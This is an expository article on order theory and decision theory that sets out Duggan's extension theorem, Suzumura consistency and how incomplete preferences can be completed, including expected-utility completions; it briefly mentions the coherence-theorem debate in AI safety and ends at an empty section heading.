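# Duggan's extension theorem and the completion of incomplete preferences

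## Incomplete preferences and what it means to complete them

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor regards the two as equally good. Completing those preferences means filling in the ranking so that it covers every pair of options, without contradicting any preference the agent already has. Mathematicians and economists have proved partial answers since 1930 to the question of whether this is always possible. Duggan (1999), in *A General Extension Theorem for Binary Relations*, gave a general answer that includes the best-known earlier ones as special cases.

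The question matters for artificial intelligence because an agent that maximises a single utility function must have complete preferences. The function assigns a number to every option, and of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. Some writers on AI safety appeal to coherence theorems to argue that sufficiently advanced agents will come to have complete preferences. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that such theorems exist.

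Even a careful person may have gaps in their preferences. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2002), in *Upper Semicontinuous Extensions of Binary Relations*, cite two reasons that the game theorist Robert Aumann gave in 1962: some choices are extremely complex, and some are so hypothetical that a person may have no view about them. They add that whether the gaps can be filled bears on rationality, since one sign that an agent's preferences are rational is that some complete and transitive ranking agrees with all of them.

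An example with three options is enough for most of what follows. The agent strictly prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, and has no preference relation between B and either of them. In a case that *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) adapts from the philosopher Joseph Raz, A is a successful career in law, A− is a slightly less successful one, and B is a successful career as a clarinettist.

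### Preference relations

A preference relation R is a set of ordered pairs of options. The pair (x, y) belongs to R when x is at least as good as y for the agent. If (x, y) and (y, x) both belong to R, x and y are level, meaning the agent is indifferent between them. If only (x, y) belongs to R, the agent strictly prefers x. If neither does, x and y are unranked. In the example, R contains only (A, A−) and the pairs of each option with itself, which belong to R because every option is at least as good as itself.

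R is complete when it ranks every pair of distinct options in at least one direction. The example is incomplete because it doesn't rank A against B or A− against B. R is transitive when it contains (x, z) whenever it contains (x, y) and (y, z). A relation containing only (x, y) and (y, z) is not transitive, and adding (x, z) makes it transitive. The example is already transitive because it contains no chain of three different options.

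### Telling a gap from a tie

An agent that is indifferent between two options and an agent that cannot rank them may behave alike when offered the pair, since each might take either option. They differ in how they respond when one option changes slightly. An agent that is indifferent between two ten-pound notes will prefer one of them once a penny is taped to it. But if an agent cannot rank a career in law against a career as a clarinettist, a slightly better office in one of them does not give it a preference. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that persists when one option becomes slightly better or worse.

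The small-improvement test can show that two options are unranked rather than level. Suppose that A− and B are level, and let A be an improved version of A−. The agent strictly prefers A to A−, so it should also strictly prefer A to B. It does not, so A− and B are not level. Since the agent strictly prefers neither A− nor B to the other, they are unranked.

Van Hees and colleagues identified exactly which form of transitivity that inference requires. The argument above assumes that if x is strictly preferred to y, and y is tied with z, then x is strictly preferred to z. The test can also be run downwards, from A and B to A− and B. It then assumes that if x is tied with y, and y is strictly preferred to z, then x is strictly preferred to z. In a third version, the change makes the option neither better nor worse. For example, a music lover enjoys two Bob Dylan concerts equally, prefers the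 second to a certain performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, and has no strict preference between the first and the opera. Concluding that the first concert and the opera are unranked requires assuming that indifference is transitive. In each version, the assumption is both necessary and sufficient for the conclusion.

An observer who accepts none of these rules can read the same pattern differently. Perhaps the agent strictly prefers A to A− and is indifferent between B and both of them. This ranking is complete but not transitive. It contains no cycle of strict preferences, so the agent can always choose an option at least as good as every other on offer. Such rankings are plausible. In *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, Bossert and Suzumura (2009) recall the psychologist Duncan Luce's example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste small differences in sugar and whose indifferences are therefore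 not transitive.

The test by itself thus shows only that a ranking is not both complete and transitive. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* (2023), Raleigh makes this point by assuming completeness and deriving a failure of transitivity. He concludes that the test can support incompleteness only for someone who already has a reason to keep transitivity. This seems right. It doesn't affect the example, where the gaps are stipulated, but it matters for anyone who tries to infer gaps from an agent's behaviour. The fact that an agent always picks something when pressed doesn't settle whether there are gaps either. Bradley observes in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) that picking a banana when an apple was available shows that the agent's preferences permitted the banana, not that they ruled out the apple.

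### Adding pairs without undoing preferences

To fill in a relation is to add pairs to it. The obvious pairs to add are the ones that transitivity demands. The transitive closure of R, written T(R), is the smallest transitive relation that contains R. A pair (x, y) belongs to T(R) exactly when a chain of R leads from x to y:

x = x₀, x₁, …, x_K = y, with every pair (x_{k−1}, x_k) in R.

The transitive closure T(R) is the smallest transitive relation containing R, because any such relation must contain the pairs joined by two steps, hence those joined by three, and so on. For the relation consisting of (x, y) and (y, z), the closure adds only (x, z). The closure can also erase strict preferences. If the agent strictly prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, chains connect every alternative to every other and back to itself, so T(R) contains all nine pairs and the three strict preferences become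 indifferences.

So a completion of R must do more than contain R. Call Q a plain extension of R if every pair in R is also in Q. The relation that contains every pair of options is complete and transitive, and it is a plain extension of any relation on those options. But it makes the agent indifferent between all of them. In the example, it contains both (A, A−) and (A−, A), so the agent's only strict preference, for A over A−, is lost. If plain extensions counted as completions, every ranking could be completed, however confused, and the result would be uninformative.

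The useful notion is that of a compatible extension. Write P(R) for the set of strict preferences in R. Then Q is a compatible extension of R if

R ⊆ Q and P(R) ⊆ P(Q).

Adding (A, B) to the example gives a compatible extension, but adding (A−, A) does not. A completion is a compatible extension that is complete and transitive, and the example has exactly five.

| Place of B in the completed ranking | Pairs added to R |
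|---|---|
| above A | (B, A), (B, A−) |
| level with A | (A, B), (B, A), (B, A−) |
| between A and A− | (A, B), (B, A−) |
| level with A− | (A, B), (A−, B), (B, A−) |
| below A− | (A, B), (A−, B) |

The candidates do not include a ranking that ties B with both A and A−, because it would lose the strict preference for A over A−. If A− is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then transitivity makes A− at least as good as A. Many people would still try this ranking first, since it treats each gap as a tie. The same problem arises in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's rankings into one. Under the Pareto rule, one option is at least as good as another for a society if everyone in it agrees that it is, so the rule leaves gaps wherever people disagree. Bossert and Suzumura describe a variant that turns those gaps into ties. The resulting social ranking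 is complete, but it can violate transitivity.

### Which relations have a completion

Not all of them do. The condition that matters is Suzumura consistency, which the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976. A relation is Suzumura-consistent if it has no cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. In symbols, if (x, y) belongs to T(R), then (y, x) does not belong to P(R). Georgescu (2017), in *Compatible extensions and consistent closures*, states the same condition as the requirement that T(R) be a compatible extension of R, which means that taking the closure preserves every strict preference.

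Bradley gives a case of a ranking that is consistent without being transitive. A teacher has only rough marks for three students.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping marks in a subject as too close to call. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. She ranks Bob and Carol level, because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley thinks she may draw that conclusion but need not, and that consistency is therefore the right requirement for incomplete preferences. Every completion of her ranking still puts Ann above Carol, because no other ranking of the two is compatible with Ann above Bob and Bob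 level with Carol.

If the teacher had ranked Ann and Carol as equal, the ranking would have no completion. Bob would tie with Carol and Carol with Ann, so any transitive relation containing these ties would make Bob at least as good as Ann. That contradicts the teacher's strict preference for Ann over Bob.

Every transitive relation is consistent, because its transitive closure adds nothing to it. Bossert and Suzumura show that the converse holds for complete relations. If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then consistency rules out a strict preference for z over x. Completeness means that x and z are ranked, so x must be at least as good as z. A consistent relation can therefore fail to be transitive only if it is incomplete.

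This also clears up the rival reading of the small-improvement test, in which the agent is indifferent between B and both of the others. Its preferences then contain the cycle A, A−, B, A, with a strict preference at the first step, so they have no completion. If B is instead unranked against both, they have five. Van Hees and colleagues prove that consistency is exactly the assumption needed to infer from the test that at least one pair of the three options is unranked. They conclude that the inconsistent cycle in the complete reading exposes the agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off, whereas the usual worry is that incomplete preferences do so.

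### The theorems before Duggan's

The oldest result concerns strict partial orders, which are transitive relations that never rank an option above itself and so contain no ties. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every strict partial order, even on an infinite set of options, extends to a strict total order, which ranks every pair of distinct options without ties. A plain extension is enough here because a larger relation with no ties cannot have turned a strict preference into a tie. Applied to the strict preference for A over A−, the theorem guarantees at least one of the three tie-free rankings in the table.

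Preferences usually contain ties, so they need a version that starts from a transitive and reflexive relation, where reflexive means that each option is at least as good as itself. Every such relation has a completion. Kenneth Arrow stated this without proof in 1951, and Bengt Hansson proved it in 1968. Arrow also showed that if the relation ranks no two options in a set against each other, then for any complete and transitive ranking of that set, some completion of the whole relation agrees with it.

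Suzumura proved in 1976 that a relation has a completion if and only if it is Suzumura-consistent. Transitivity is sufficient for a completion to exist, but not necessary. A corollary, which appears in *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), is that if a transitive relation leaves x and y unranked, it has a completion with x strictly above y and another with y strictly above x.

Because an unranked pair can be completed in either direction, an incomplete relation can be recovered from its completions. Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller proved in 1941 that every strict partial order is the intersection of strict total orders that contain it, meaning that a pair belongs to the original relation exactly when it belongs to all of them. Andrikopoulos (2017), in *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories*, explains how this follows from Szpilrajn's theorem. For each unranked pair,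 one extension orders it one way and another orders it the other way, so the intersection leaves it unranked. Donaldson and Weymark (1998), in *A quasiordering is the intersection of orderings*, proved the counterpart for reflexive and transitive relations, where the completions may contain ties.

In the example, two completions are enough to recover the agent's preferences. One puts B above A and the other puts B below A−. Apart from each option's ranking against itself, they agree only that A is better than A−, as in the agent's original preference relation. Any single completion adds an opinion about B that the agent does not have, but the rankings shared by all the completions do not. Incomplete preferences of this kind have the same structure as the unanimous judgements of a committee whose members each have a complete ranking.

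By 1998, there were good theorems for strict partial orders, for reflexive and transitive relations, and for consistent relations, but each was either proved separately or derived from another theorem. Peter Fishburn had derived Hansson's theorem from Szpilrajn's by grouping equally ranked options, ordering the groups, and then separating the options again. Donaldson and Weymark built on Suzumura's theorem. Bossert (1999), in *Intersection Quasi-Orderings*, then reached their result by applying the grouping method to Dushnik and Miller's theorem. There was still no single argument that proved all of these results.

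## Duggan's theorem, its proof and what follows from it

The earlier theorems differ in the kind of ranking they start from and the kind they produce. Duggan's theorem applies to any class of relations that meets two conditions, and the earlier results follow by choosing particular classes.

### The two conditions

A collection of relations is nested if, of any two relations in it, one contains the other. A class C of relations is closed upward if the union of every nested collection of relations in C is also in C. C is arc-receptive if, for every transitive relation Q in C and any distinct options x and y with (y, x) not in Q, T(Q ∪ {(x, y)}) is also in C.

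Arc-receptivity means that we can add one new pair, along with the pairs that transitivity then requires, and the resulting relation will still be in the class. When we put x above y, transitivity requires only that x and everything at least as good as x go above y and everything that y is at least as good as. Szpilrajn's original proof, as Andrikopoulos describes it, already used this step. In the example with A, A− and B, adding (A−, B) requires adding only (A, B).

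Upward closure matters when the process of adding pairs never ends. For example, on an infinite set of options, the class of relations that contain only finitely many pairs is arc-receptive, since adding a pair to a finite relation and taking the transitive closure gives another finite relation. But the class is not closed upward, because the union of infinitely many of these relations may be infinite. No relation in the class is complete, since a complete relation on an infinite set contains infinitely many pairs.

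The theorem, as Georgescu restates it, is this. Let C be closed upward and arc-receptive. If R is Suzumura-consistent and T(R) is in C, then

T(R) = ⋂ {Q ∈ C : Q is a completion of R}.

So R has at least one completion in C, and the only pairs common to all such completions are those in R and those that transitivity adds.

### The proof

Both halves of the proof depend on what happens when we add a single pair. Let Q be transitive, let x and y be distinct options with (y, x) not in Q, and write Q′ for T(Q ∪ {(x, y)}). Then Q′ contains no tie that was not already in Q. (An option's ranking against itself counts here as a tie.)

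To see this, suppose that Q′ ties a with b and Q does not. Then a loop of pairs runs from a to b and back to a. The loop must use the new pair (x, y), because otherwise the transitivity of Q would have put both (a, b) and (b, a) in Q. After using (x, y), the loop runs from y to x through pairs in Q before it uses (x, y) again. By transitivity, (y, x) is in Q, which contradicts the assumption.

Adding the pair therefore reverses no strict preference. Q′ keeps every pair in Q, so a strict preference for a over b could disappear only if Q′ also contained (b, a), which would be a new tie.

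**Existence.** Consider all the relations in C that are transitive and are compatible extensions of T(R). There is at least one, namely T(R) itself. The union of any nested collection of them is another:

- It is in C, because C is closed upward.
- It is transitive. If it contains (x, y) and (y, z), these pairs come from two relations in the collection. The larger of the two contains both pairs, and so contains (x, z).
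- It preserves the strict preferences of T(R). If T(R) strictly prefers x to y, no relation in the collection contains (y, x), so the union doesn't either.

By Zorn's lemma, a non-empty family of sets that contains the union of every nested collection of its members has a maximal member, one that no other member properly contains. The family here meets these conditions, so let Q be a maximal member of it. If Q left two distinct options x and y unranked, T(Q ∪ {(x, y)}) would be in C by arc-receptivity and would preserve every strict preference by the argument above. It would then be a larger member of the family, contradicting the maximality of Q. So Q is complete. It also preserves the strict preferences of T(R), which include those of R because R is consistent, so Q is a completion of R.

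**Intersection.** Every completion of R is transitive and contains R, so it contains T(R). We must still show that any pair missing from T(R) is also missing from some completion in C. Suppose (x, y) is missing from T(R), with x and y distinct. Let S = T(T(R) ∪ {(y, x)}), which is in C by arc-receptivity. S cannot contain (x, y), because that would tie x with y, and adding (y, x) creates no ties. So S ranks y strictly above x. By the existence half, S has a completion in C, which preserves this strict ranking and therefore omits (x, y). For a missing pair of the form (x, x), we apply the existence half to the relations in C that omit (x, x), since they also form a closed-upward and arc-receptive class.

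Georgescu extended the existence half to graded preferences, in which one option can be at least as good as another to a degree between 0 and 1. She listed a graded version of the full theorem as an open problem.

### The earlier theorems as special cases

Three classes yield the five earlier results.

| Class C | What the theorem gives | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Strict partial orders | Each is the intersection of the strict total orders that contain it | Szpilrajn; Dushnik and Miller |
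| Reflexive and transitive relations | Each is the intersection of its completions | Hansson; Donaldson and Weymark |
| All transitive relations | Every consistent relation has a completion | Suzumura |

All three are closed upward, for the reasons given in the proof. The second and third are arc-receptive because the closure is transitive by definition and a reflexive relation stays reflexive when pairs are added. For strict partial orders, adding a pair creates no new ties, so it never ranks an option against itself. The converse of Suzumura's theorem also holds and has an elementary proof. If Q is a completion of R, then Q contains T(R). Since Q never reverses a strict preference of R, neither does T(R), so R is consistent. *Theory Szpilrajn* contains a formal proof of Hansson's case, checked by the proof assistant Isabelle.

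The class of transitive relations whose only ties are those already in T(R) also meets both conditions, so every consistent relation has a completion that adds no ties beyond those that transitivity forces. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for reflexive and transitive relations with the grouping method that Fishburn used.

Three of the example's five completions have no ties, and the intersection of these three, like that of all five, is the original relation. Zorn's lemma, applied to the reflexive and transitive relations, yields a completion with ties. The ranking that puts B level with A contains all the pairs in the ranking with B above A and all those in the ranking with B in between. So the two rankings with ties are maximal, and the other three are complete but not maximal.

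In their 1941 paper *Partially Ordered Sets*, Dushnik and Miller defined the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of total orders whose intersection is that partial order. The example has dimension two, because two of the rankings without ties are enough to recover it.

Some natural properties of preferences are not arc-receptive. Caradonna and Chambers (2023), in *A Note on Invariant Extensions of Preorders*, study preferences that stay the same under some transformation of the options, such as delaying every reward by a day. Adding one pair to such a relation breaks the property unless we also add all the delayed copies of the pair. In one of their examples, which we can read as a choice between two dated rewards, the agent prefers the first reward on any day to the second reward a day earlier or a day later. It has no preference between them on the same day. Suppose that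 a completion unaffected by delay made the second reward at least as good as the first today. The same would then hold tomorrow, and this cycle would follow:

second today ≥ first today > second tomorrow ≥ first tomorrow > second today.

So every completion of this kind puts the first reward above the second on the same day, although transitivity alone does not require it. Such completions exist, but their intersection is larger than T(R). For some other invariance properties, Caradonna and Chambers find that a completion with the property may not even exist. The same difficulty arises for preferences over gambles.

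### Treating gaps as ties

Duggan also used his theorem to describe relations as unions of rankings. Duality makes this possible. The dual of R, written D(R), contains (x, y) exactly when R does not contain (y, x). Taking the dual twice gives back R. Duality reverses containment, so it turns intersections into unions.

Suppose a relation R is complete, contains every pair (x, x), and is negatively transitive, meaning that if (x, y) and (y, z) are both missing from R, so is (x, z). Then D(R) is a strict partial order. It is transitive because R is negatively transitive, and it contains no pair (x, x) because R contains them all. By Dushnik and Miller's theorem, D(R) is the intersection of the strict total orders L that contain it. Taking duals, R is the union of the relations D(L). Each D(L) consists of L and all the pairs (x, x), so it is a linear order, a complete and transitive ranking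 without ties between distinct options. Each D(L) lies inside R because L contains D(R). This proves Duggan's result that a complete, negatively transitive relation is the union of all the linear orders inside it.

In the example, the original relation contains only the strict preference for A over A−. Its dual contains every pair except (A−, A), so A remains strictly above A−, and the gaps between B and the other two options become ties. By Duggan's result, the dual is the union of the same three linear orders whose intersection is the original relation. If each order belongs to a member of a committee, the original relation contains the pairs that every member accepts, and the dual contains the pairs that at least one member accepts. Luce's coffee drinker has a ranking of the second kind.

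### Undominated options

An option is undominated if no other available option is strictly preferred to it. In the example, A and B are undominated and A− is not. Duality implies that if x is undominated, then for each alternative, some completion ranks x at least as high as that alternative. This result is only partial, because different alternatives might require different completions.

Banerjee and Pattanaik (1996), in *A note on a property of maximal sets and choice*, proved that when R is reflexive and transitive, the undominated options are exactly those that at least one completion ranks at the top, possibly tied with others. One direction is immediate, since if R ranks some available option strictly above x, so does every completion.

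For the other direction, let x be undominated. Add (x, y) to R for every available option y, and take the transitive closure. If this reversed a strict preference, some loop would contain that preference and at least one added pair. Between one added pair and the next, the loop runs from some option y back to x using only pairs in R, so y is at least as good as x in R. Since x is undominated, R must already contain (x, y). This holds for every added pair in the loop, so the whole loop was already in R, which is impossible because a transitive relation has no loop containing a strict preference. The enlarged relation is therefore a compatible extension of R with x at the top, and any completion of it keeps x there.

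Consistency alone would not be enough. In the teacher's ranking of her three students, Carol is undominated because nobody is strictly above her, but every completion puts Ann above her. Andrikopoulos excludes ties instead of assuming transitivity, and uses the result to generalise a theorem about games that Sophie Bade proved in 2005. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, from which no player prefers to deviate alone. Bade's theorem is that when players have incomplete preferences, the equilibria of a game are exactly those of the games obtained by completing every player's preferences.

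The completion may have to change with the options on offer. Suppose the agent picks B when offered A and B, and picks A− when offered A− and B. Both picks are undominated, but no single completion ranks each pick at the top of its pair, since it would have to make A− at least as good as A. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, find the same dependence for utility functions. If a reflexive and transitive relation has a utility function that respects its ties and strict preferences, then each set of available options has such a function that is highest on exactly the undominated options. They show that in general no single function does this for every set. With all three options available, the function must give A and B the same value and A− a lower one, but with only A− and B available, it must give those two the same value.

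### Choosing and finding a completion

The theorem does not single out one completion. An agent with ten options and no preferences among them has 3,628,800 completions without ties, and many more with ties. The agent's existing preferences do not help choose among completions, because any pair that T(R) leaves unranked can be completed in either direction. According to Caradonna and Chambers, if an agent's preferences over some of the options satisfy one of the broad range of rationality conditions that Duggan's theorem covers, an observer can never use those preferences to refute the hypothesis that the agent satisfies the condition on all of the options.

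Picking one completion therefore requires a further criterion. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) uses a measure of distance between relations to look for the complete ranking closest to the original. The paper connects this criterion to maximal completions, those that no other completion properly contains. In the example, the maximal completions are the two rankings with ties, so maximality alone doesn't determine whether to put B level with A or with A−. A different measure of distance could favour a different ranking, and the agent's preferences give no reason to use one measure over another.

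Finding a completion is a separate problem. It is easy with finitely many options, since one can repeatedly choose an unranked pair, add it in either direction and take the closure until every pair is ranked. Much the same procedure works for a countable set of options, one that can be listed in a sequence. One can go through a list of all the pairs, add each one that is still unranked when its turn comes, and take the union of all the stages. According to *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024), such countable cases do not need the axiom of choice, but the general theorems do.

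The general proof relies on Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice. The proof shows that a maximal relation exists without describing one. Suppose an agent's options are sets of real numbers, and the agent prefers each set to its proper subsets. These preferences have a completion, but the proof gives no rule for ranking two sets when neither contains the other.

Szpilrajn's theorem, at least, follows from a weaker form of choice, the ultrafilter axiom, according to *Logical compactness and constraint satisfaction problems* (2016). The theorem in turn implies that every set has a linear order. But *A note on ded κ and the part-whole principle* (2026) cites a result of Mathias that the standard axioms without choice, even together with the assumption that every set has a linear order, do not prove that every partial order extends to a linear order.

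## Why a completion need not maximise expected utility

Duggan's theorem applies to any options, including gambles, so consistent but incomplete preferences over gambles always have a completion. But that completion may not be one that an expected-utility maximiser could hold.

A gamble assigns probabilities to outcomes. An agent maximises expected utility if there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, and the agent ranks gambles by the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. Write αp + (1 − α)r for the mixture that yields gamble p with probability α and gamble r otherwise. A ranking of gambles has the expected-utility form exactly when it is complete and transitive and meets two further conditions:

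- **Independence.** p is at least as good as q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r, for every r and every α strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity.** If every mixture of p and q that gives p positive weight is strictly preferred to r, then q is at least as good as r.

Duggan's proof as it stands cannot guarantee that a completion satisfies either independence or continuity. The class of relations satisfying independence fails one of the proof's two requirements, and the class of continuous relations fails the other.

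### Independence needs a larger closure

The relation that ranks each gamble only against itself is transitive and satisfies independence. If we add a single pair (p, q) of distinct gambles, the transitive closure adds nothing more, because there is no other pair of distinct gambles to combine it with. But independence also requires ½p + ½r to be at least as good as ½q + ½r for every gamble r, and the closure lacks these pairs. So the class of independent relations is not arc-receptive.

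The remedy is to add more pairs at each step. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, keep track of them in a standard way. The difference p − q lists how the probability of each outcome changes when p replaces q. Under independence, the ranking of p and q depends only on these changes, and multiplying them all by the same positive number does not affect it. A transitive, reflexive and independent relation therefore corresponds to a set K of acceptable changes. K contains the sum of any two of its members and every positive multiple of each. Putting p above q then means enlarging K to include every change of the form k + λ(p − q), with k in K and λ ≥ 0.

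As in Duggan's proof, this creates no new ties. Suppose the enlarged set contains both v and −v, but K does not. Then v = k₁ + λ₁d and −v = k₂ + λ₂d, and adding the two equations gives

k₁ + k₂ + (λ₁ + λ₂)d = 0.

At least one of the λs is positive, since otherwise K would already contain v and −v. Dividing by the sum of the λs shows that −d is in K, so q was already at least as good as p, which contradicts the assumption that (q, p) was missing. The union of a nested collection of independent relations is also independent, so the rest of the existence proof still holds. Therefore every transitive, reflexive and independent relation over gambles has an independent completion.

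Demuynck (2009), in *A general extension result with applications to convexity, homotheticity and monotonicity*, made this kind of substitution a general method by generalising Suzumura's theorem to functions other than the transitive closure. *An algebraic approach to revealed preferences* (2021), which builds on his work, defines a closure by three properties: it keeps every pair it starts with, adding pairs to the input never removes any from the output, and applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. Demuynck's applications include homotheticity, which requires that scaling two bundles of goods by the same factor leave their ranking unchanged, and monotonicity, which requires that more be better.

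*Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) notes that checking Demuynck's conditions in a given case requires "non-trivial effort". Demuynck also applied his method to convexity, roughly the requirement that a blend of two bundles be no worse than the worse of them. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) points out that he used a stronger form of convexity, so his conditions are sufficient for an ordinary convex completion but not necessary.

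Caradonna and Chambers have a narrower result that is easier to use. It covers families of transformations that commute, such as delays, where applying any two in either order has the same effect. If such a family preserves a consistent relation, it also preserves some completion of that relation.

Mixing does not commute, because mixing a gamble first with r and then with s gives s more weight than mixing in the opposite order. Caradonna and Chambers avoid this problem by adding the same quantities to both sides of a comparison, since the order of addition does not matter. They obtain a completion that satisfies independence for every rational α. For α = ½, if p is at least as good as q, then ½q cannot be strictly better than ½p. If it were, adding ½q to both sides would make q better than ½p + ½q, and adding ½p to both sides would make ½p + ½q better than p, so q would be better than p,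 contradicting the assumption.

Without commuting transformations, there may be no suitable completion at all. Caradonna and Chambers consider endless streams of prizes and require that putting the same prize in front of two streams leave their ranking unchanged. Let x and y be the streams that repeat one prize forever, and let ax be the stream that starts with prize a and continues with x. Suppose the agent strictly prefers ax to by, and bx to ay. If a completion made y at least as good as x, it would contain the cycle

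by ≥ bx > ay ≥ ax > by.

So every completion of the required kind puts x above y. Two more preferences of the same form, for cy over dx and for dy over cx, force it to put y above x. (The paper prints this second pair with x and y swapped, which would not produce the conflict.) The four preferences together are consistent and have ordinary completions, but no completion has the required property.

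### Continuity can fail in the limit

Suppose that a gamble gives a cure with probability a, a cash prize with probability b, and otherwise nothing. For each whole number n, let Rₙ rank (a, b) at least as high as (a′, b′) when

a ≥ a′ and na + b ≥ na′ + b′.

Under Rₙ, an extra percentage point in the chance of the cure makes up for losing up to n points in the chance of the prize. Each Rₙ is transitive, continuous and incomplete, satisfies independence, and is a compatible extension of the one before.

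Their union is the lexicographic order, which ranks gambles by the chance of the cure and uses b, the chance of the prize, only to break ties. This order is complete, transitive and independent, but not continuous. Every mixture of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) that gives (1, 0) some weight offers a better than even chance of the cure, so it is strictly better than (0.5, 0.5). Continuity would then require (0.5, 0) to be at least as good as (0.5, 0.5), but it is strictly worse. The class of continuous relations is therefore not closed upward.

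No real-valued function can represent the lexicographic order, whether or not it is an expected utility. Suppose u did. For each a below 1, u(a, 1 − a) would be greater than u(a, 0), so some rational number would lie between them. Different values of a would give different rational numbers, because every gamble with the higher a has the higher utility. The values of a could then be listed in a sequence, as the rational numbers can, which is impossible.

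The lexicographic order is already complete, so its only completion is itself, and an agent that holds it has no expected-utility completion. The lexicographic order is also a completion of the preferences R₁, but R₁ has an expected-utility completion too. It ranks gambles by 2a + b, which is their expected utility when the cure has utility 2, the prize 1 and nothing 0.

### Sets of utility functions

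Under R₁, one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both of two expected utilities, a and a + b. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that incomplete preferences over gambles have this form under quite general conditions. McCarthy and colleagues state the theorem for outcomes that form a compact metric space, such as a finite set or the amounts of money between two bounds. The preferences must be reflexive, transitive and independent. They must also be continuous, in the sense that if pₙ converges to p, qₙ converges to q, and every pₙ is at least as good as the corresponding qₙ, then p is at least as good as q. There is then a set U of utility functions such that p is at least as good as q exactly when every function in U gives p at least as high an expected utility as q.

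The condition on limits is stronger than the continuity condition above. McCarthy and colleagues show that the weaker condition is enough when there are finitely many outcomes, but not when there are infinitely many.

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets such preferences as unanimous agreement among a family of complete ones. The family is like the earlier committee, except that every member maximises expected utility. However, a member's ranking need not be a completion, because it can turn a strict preference into indifference. For example, R₁ ranks (0.5, 0.5) strictly above (0.5, 0), but the member who considers only a is indifferent between them.

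A weighted average of the functions in U gives an expected-utility completion if every function has positive weight, because the average is itself a utility function and preserves strict preferences. If p is strictly preferred to q, no function in U ranks q higher, and at least one ranks p higher, since otherwise p and q would be ranked equally. The average therefore ranks p strictly higher. For R₁, equal weights yield the ranking by 2a + b.

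If U is infinite, the average may not exist. McCarthy and colleagues show that a countable list of functions is enough for gambles that have finitely many possible results, all drawn from a countable set of outcomes. They rescale the functions to keep the sum finite and give the i-th one weight 2⁻ⁱ. Dubra and his co-authors proved that a suitable function also exists in their setting. Such a function need not exist in general. McCarthy and colleagues construct preferences that have a set U but contain an uncountable sequence of options, each strictly better than all the later ones. The argument about rational numbers then rules out any single function that respects every strict preference.

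If an agent's preferences have at least one expected-utility completion, they can be recovered from the set of all such completions. If v is the utility function of one such completion, then v + nu also represents a completion for every u in U and every whole number n. If p is not at least as good as q, some u in U ranks q above p, and v + nu does too when n is large enough. The original relation is therefore the intersection of its expected-utility completions, much as T(R) is the intersection of its completions in Duggan's theorem.

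### An undominated option that no weighting puts first

But the completions that maximise expected utility can be a small fraction of all completions. Suppose U contains two functions and there are three options.

| Option | First function | Second function | Average with weight w on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | w |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two functions disagree about every pair, so the agent has no ranking between any two of the options. Z is undominated, so by Banerjee and Pattanaik's result some completion ranks it first among the three. But no weighting of the two functions ranks Z first, because either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5.

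A fair coin flip between X and Y scores (0.5, 0.5), so the agent strictly prefers it to Z. This means that no completion satisfying independence can rank Z first, even a discontinuous one. Suppose a completion ranks Z at least as high as both X and Y. Z is equivalent to a coin flip that gives Z either way. By independence, replacing Z with X on heads does not improve this flip, and neither does then replacing Z with Y on tails. The completion therefore ranks Z at least as high as the coin flip between X and Y, which contradicts the agent's strict preference for that flip.

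More generally, with finitely many options and utility functions, no weighting makes an option best if and only if some gamble over the options scores higher than it on every function. If Z scored (0.6, 0.6), no such gamble would exist, and Z would be best for every w from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent that can randomise therefore has a reason to avoid the original Z, since it could choose a gamble that scores higher on every function. An agent restricted to the three options does not have this reason.

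The same case is a problem for the proposal to choose the complete ranking closest to the agent's preferences. In *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, Hiroki Nishimura and Efe Ok measure closeness by counting, for each set of available options, those that are undominated under one ranking but not the other, and adding up the counts over all the sets. In the example with A, A− and B, putting B level with A changes the undominated options only when just A− and B are on offer, so the distance is 1. Putting B level with A− makes B dominated both when just A and B are on offer and when all three are, so the distance is 2. The criterion therefore selects the ranking that puts B level with A.

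Nishimura and Ok prove that on a finite set, the closest complete ranking is always a maximal completion. To find it, we take each completion, count how many options each option is at least as good as, including itself, raise 2 to the power of each count, and add up the results. The completions with the highest total are the closest, and there may be more than one. In the example, the two rankings with ties have totals of 18 and 16. If we instead measure distance by counting the pairs on which two rankings differ, all three tie-free completions of the example are equally close to the original, and closer than either ranking with ties.

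The criterion ranks X, Y and Z equally, since this leaves every set of undominated options unchanged. No weighting of the two utility functions can rank them equally, because the agent prefers a coin flip between X and Y to Z. The criterion does not reflect this preference because it uses only the options it is given, and the coin flip is not one of them. It is a reasonable way to predict choices from a fixed list, but a poor way to find a utility function.

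### Should incomplete preferences satisfy independence?

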